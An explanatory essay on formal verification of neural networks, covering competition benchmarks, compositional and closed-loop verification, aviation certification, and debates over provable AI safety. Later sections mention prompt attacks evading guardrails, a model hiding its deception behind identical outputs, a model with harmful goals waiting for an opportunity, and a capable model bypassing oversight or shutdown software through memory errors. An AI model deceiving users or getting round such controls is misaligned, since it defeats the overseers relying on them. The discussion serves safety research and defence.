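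Proofs can also fail because the property is false. The competition includes 45 robustness properties for three networks that recognise traffic signs. In 2026, no tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36. In 2024, under looser rules for counterexamples, it refuted all 45. These refutations are useful to developers because each counterexample is a specific picture on which the network fails.

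### Beyond pixel noise

Camera movement, tilt and bad weather change thousands of pixels together, and real images seldom change one pixel independently of the others. One way to express such a change is to place a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator takes a few numbers that describe the change and produces the altered image. The verifier then treats both networks as one and lets only those numbers vary.

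The Marabou team used this method for slanted handwritten digits. NeuralSAT solved all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 properties and refuting 8. The guarantee covers the slanted digits that the generator can draw, so its value depends on the generator's quality. Someone could try the same method with snow, but would first need a generator whose snow affects the classifier the way real snow does.

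Another benchmark, MetaRoom, calculates how an image changes when an indoor robot's camera moves. NeuralSAT solved 98 of its 100 instances. The movements are tiny, though. The designers give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples.

Nguyen's group is also studying other forms of robustness. Duong lists two joint papers from 2026, *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (at the software engineering conference FSE) and *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (at the computer vision conference CVPR).

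### Verifying a network in pieces

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. A verifier stores bounds for every layer, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), and can run out of memory before it runs out of time. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Duong and colleagues say that verifiers can currently handle "small" networks such as VGG, and that networks are growing faster than GPU memory.

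Their answer is a method called CoVeNN, which Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) describe in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. It turns one large problem into a sequence of smaller ones that an existing verifier can solve. In the simplest case, with the network cut in two, the reasoning goes:

1. Choose a condition A on the values that pass from the first part to the second.
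2. Prove that every input satisfying P makes the first part produce values that satisfy A.
3. Prove that every set of values satisfying A makes the second part produce an output that satisfies Q.

The two proofs together establish the property for the whole network. The difficulty is choosing the condition A. The previous section's example was a network that adds two neurons, a and b, and the task was to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. Suppose someone cuts that network just before the addition. The condition "a and b are each at most 2" is true, but it allows an output of 4, so step 3 fails. The condition "a + b is at most 2" is also true, but it makes step 3 trivial and step 2 as hard as the original problem. CoVeNN looks for a condition between these extremes by refining its conditions repeatedly until they are precise enough.

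The team tested CoVeNN on 7 networks and 140 properties and reports that it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers, which is a large gain, though on a small sample. CoVeNN eases only the memory problem, since a piece of a network can still have too many activation patterns to search.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

A proof about a single ACAS Xu decision applies to the inputs the network receives, whether or not they are accurate. If the distance sensor reads 56,000 feet and the intruder is really at 50,000, Nguyen's rule holds for the reading but does not guarantee anything about the actual situation. The rule also does not cover what happens after the aircraft turns. Verifying the network together with the system it steers is called closed-loop verification. A yearly event, ARCH-COMP, compares tools for this without ranking them.

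*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools, which do not include NeuralSAT, and the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. In one benchmark, a car follows another, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car in front suddenly slows, and the tool must prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds, or 50 decisions in a row. At the start, the speed of each car is known to within 0.2.

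VerticalCAS is an aircraft benchmark related to ACAS Xu. It advises pilots to climb or descend, using nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has only 100 hidden neurons. Every second, one network receives the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft, and the time left until the two lose horizontal separation. The property is that the aircraft always keep the minimum separation that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use for ACAS Xu.

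Even in this small system, the number of possibilities can grow quickly. While the advice is "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations each second, so ten seconds allow 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of choices. The verifier must also compute a region containing every position the aircraft could have reached, and any overestimate in one second carries over into the next. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark assumes that the aircraft fly at constant horizontal speed and that the intruder stays at constant altitude. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

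A proof about one step can establish a property of a whole sequence, and NeuralSAT has produced such proofs on small problems. The VNN-COMP benchmark Cersyve covers simulated control tasks. In each, a network called a safety certificate defines a set of states. The verifier must check that every state in the set is safe and that the controller's next action from any of them leads to another state in the set. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The benchmark's designers build the controller and the equations of motion into the network, so an ordinary verifier can check both conditions. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, proving six certificates correct and finding faults in the other six.

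These tasks describe a system's state with two to six numbers, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. The proofs also depend on the equations of motion being right. The quadrotor benchmark replaces those equations with a small network trained to approximate them. NeuralSAT solved none of the benchmark's problems, and α,β-CROWN's 80 correct answers apply to the approximation. Someone would still have to show how closely a real quadrotor follows it.

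## What verification can offer the safety of larger AI systems

Proofs like Nguyen's are closest to official use in aviation, which he cites as a precedent for formal methods. His slides, proposal and research plans do not discuss how aviation regulators certify neural networks, guarantees for language models, or "guaranteed safe AI" (a programme for proving that advanced AI systems are safe) and its critics, so the comparisons with these topics are not his.

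### Evidence for certifying aircraft

Regulators normally expect developers of aircraft software to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Developers can't do this for a trained network, because no requirement explains why one of its weights is 0.31 and not 0.29. Liu, a principal engineer at the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, writes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that existing standards are often insufficient or inapplicable for machine learning. He considers formal verification a promising way to comply with regulators' newer guidance.

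Collins tried this in a joint project with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applying formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Together with some statistical techniques, the methods produced evidence on whether the network was stable, was robust and behaved as intended, all of which matter for key objectives in EASA's guidance. The estimate is for maintenance on the ground, so a mistake is less immediately dangerous than wrong advice from ACAS Xu.

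Rules for AI in aviation are still being written. EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 (Aviación al Día, 2025). It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA presents the framework as a response to the EU's AI Act. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning since 2019, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish development and assurance guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025).

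A proof counts as evidence only if its input condition P describes the conditions in which the network will operate, which engineers call the operational design domain. Liu reports that engineers usually approximate this domain by taking the range of each input in the training data and allowing every combination of values. Real measurements are often correlated, though. Suppose two neighbouring temperature sensors each read between 0 and 100 degrees but never differ by more than 10. Then only 19% of the allowed combinations are possible. A verifier may find a counterexample in the other 81%, such as one sensor at 0 and the other at 100. That counterexample is irrelevant to certification, but it stops the verifier from proving the property.

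Liu's remedy is the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. This region has flat sides, so engineers can describe it with linear inequalities, which leading verifiers already accept.

However, the hull inherits any gaps in the data. If no recorded flight encountered severe icing, the hull may leave out the readings that icing produces, and the proof will not cover them. Testing can miss the same readings. A proof covers every input inside the chosen region, but engineers still have to justify their choice of region, and they probably need a monitor that warns when the aircraft leaves it.

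### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others proposed proving safety for AI systems far more general than an aircraft adviser. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three components, which Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, summarises before criticising them:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
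- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

Nguyen's properties cover only what the network outputs, not what happens afterwards. A guarantee about outcomes has to rule out every unsafe state, for every permitted starting state and every chain of events that the world model allows while the AI acts. The closed-loop aircraft benchmarks are small examples in which the world model consists of equations of motion and the specification is a minimum separation. A guarantee for an assistant that sends emails, buys goods and runs code would need a model of the people, markets and computers it affects.

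The case for attempting this is that people care about consequences, and no property of a single output rules out harm several steps later, even when the output looks harmless.

Hatfield-Dodds replies that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds says the proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

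This is a strong objection to the most ambitious specifications, but weaker specifications are still possible. A synthesis machine could run a program proved to reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens. New pathogens would get through, but the proof would need no model of the human body. Even an incomplete world model is useful if it is written down, because people can inspect it. Anyone who reads the VerticalCAS benchmark can see that it assumes the intruder aircraft stays at constant altitude, and can compare that assumption with flight records.

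The most visible progress since 2024 concerns the verifier, because AI systems have become good at writing proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this. But the argument is consistent with the programme's history, since critics doubted the world model from the start, and easier proofs don't show that a world model is accurate.

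### How far the objections reach Nguyen's claim

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he thinks some of its advocates claim too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, and has worked at Anthropic. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes an AI agent he helped develop there with Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues. The agent infers properties a program should have and then tests them. It found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Nguyen's DIG has a similar purpose.

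Hatfield-Dodds's first objection in the talk is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. Results from the verification competition support him, since even the best verifier left many questions about small vision transformers unanswered, and language models are also transformers. The objection doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, where the leading tools settle every standard property.

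He adds that conclusions which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". NeuralSAT's proofs do this, but a safety margin can absorb the rounding error in a small network, so "irrelevant" is too strong. The criticism is much harder to answer for borderline results or networks with billions of parameters.

Specification is a problem for Nguyen's case whatever the size of the AI system. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that describes a system, the implementation that runs, and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Wayne teaches and advocates TLA+, a language for checking the designs of software systems. TLA+ can express rules such as "at most one traffic light is ever green",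 but Wayne calls it nonsense that formal methods will solve AI-driven software development once and for all. Nguyen's case holds where engineers can write a precise rule of this kind, as they did for a distant, slow intruder.

NeuralSAT can prove that a network's output score stays below a threshold without a model of the physical world. Concluding from this proof that the aircraft is safe does require such a model, which is difficult to build.

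Hatfield-Dodds also criticises the idea of building verified software tools instead of generally capable AI. He expects such tools to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks users would soon turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take and carrying out each answer. His criticism does not apply to Nguyen's proposal, which is to verify trained networks rather than replace them.

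### What NIST's proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content. The theorem itself establishes something much narrower than the announced claim, which would mean that nobody could ever prove a set of guardrails secure, whether useful or useless.

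Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He takes a prompt x and a number n, and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". The argument goes:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, while the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. The statement is therefore true of some blocked prompts.
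2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and print it.
3. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program far shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot verify any such proof.

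Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block the prompt. A filter that refuses every prompt, though useless, is finite and lets nothing through. The prompt x in the proof is also, by definition, one that the policy already blocks.

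The conclusion may still hold for practical guardrails, but for a different reason. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate. This evidence is enough to support NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

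Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, extends the argument to formal verifiers and makes a similar unsupported inference. He considers a record of an input, an output and a policy, and proves that, once n is large enough, no fixed verifier can prove the combined statement "this record complies with the policy, and every program that outputs it is longer than n bits". He infers that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply, but a verifier could prove the first half of the statement without the second. If the policy is that an output must not exceed 2.5, a verifier can prove compliance by comparing the output with 2.5, however random the output's digits are.

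Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That could help with systems too large to verify as a whole, although someone would still have to write the policy as a formula. A NeuralSAT certificate is more general because it covers every input in a range.

Neither theorem limits what NeuralSAT tries to do, because a ReLU network has only finitely many activation patterns to search.

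### Guarantees for language models

Gagandeep Singh, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, disputes the view that formal verification cannot scale to language models. In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, he presents methods for certifying properties such as the security of generated code and the risk of catastrophic conversations. He considers benchmarks, red teaming and adversarial attacks less rigorous, and promises "stronger generalization guarantees than standard evaluation approaches". Such guarantees concern how far a result extends beyond the cases tested, and can still leave some chance of failure.

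An absolute guarantee, like those NeuralSAT gives, means no allowed input produces a violation. A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on how often violations occur. To obtain one, researchers define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample and count the failures. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts would be 0.997^1,000, or just under 5%.

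Sampling needs no access to the weights and works for a model of any size, so the objection about scale largely doesn't apply to it. But it gives a much weaker guarantee. A failure rate of 0.3% allows 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The result also applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, and an attacker can look for prompts outside it. Nguyen's worry about average accuracy applies to sampling too.

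Security flaws in code can be at least partly defined, because many belong to known types. Deception is harder to define in terms of inputs and outputs. If a model tells a user that a file does not exist when it does, the model may be mistaken or it may be hiding the file. The input and output can be identical in both cases, and the difference lies in what the model represents as true and why it produced the sentence. Nguyen's properties constrain only inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same properties, whatever happens inside them. A formula for deception would have to identify the model's beliefs among its internal values, and researchers have no reliable general way to do that.

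A model with harmful goals could also behave well on every input that satisfies P, then cause harm when an input outside that range gives it an opportunity. A proof over all inputs could rule out the harmful act without mentioning goals, but Q would then have to define harm for every situation. For example, the same command to copy a database may be a backup or a theft, depending on who authorised it.

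Engineers can state some narrower rules exactly, for example that an agent never sends data to an address outside an approved list. Ordinary software around the model can enforce this rule. Engineers can then try to prove that the software enforces it, without having to analyse the model's weights.

### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software became much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic argues that such proofs are necessary because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and says that they previously took experts years.

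The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running code on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. The researchers turned these tests into properties to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, where the tests feed data into the libraries. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

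This is Nguyen's argument for moving from testing to proof, applied to code. The researchers had an advantage over people verifying a pedestrian detector because the fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure.

According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. The kernel of Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs, checks them against the stated properties, so nobody has to read them. APTPchecker does the same job for NeuralSAT's proofs. The guarantee for Claude's proofs depends on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have other bugs.

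In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google used AI-written proofs to verify much richer properties, including the security of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One of the security properties they proved is forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone later steals a key. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that users must trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

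Human guidance matters at that stage because a correct proof of the wrong property is of little use. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 turned Anthropic's agent software into formal models and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result as a way to find bugs but deny that such a run proves the code correct, since a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

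These proofs are about the libraries, not about Claude or any other neural network. Claude's proofs would still hold if it were deceptive in other settings, because Rocq's kernel checks them without relying on Claude's honesty. People can therefore use proofs from an AI system they don't trust, but the proofs don't show whether the system is safe.

Verification is most clearly useful for AI safety in the software that surrounds a model, such as the programs that restrict its network access, record its actions or shut it down. A memory error in one of these programs could let a capable model bypass it, and a proof can rule out such errors. Developers could also use AI to prove verifiers such as NeuralSAT correct. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. A filter proved correct would restrict an agent to approved addresses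 but would still let it send a harmful message to one of them.
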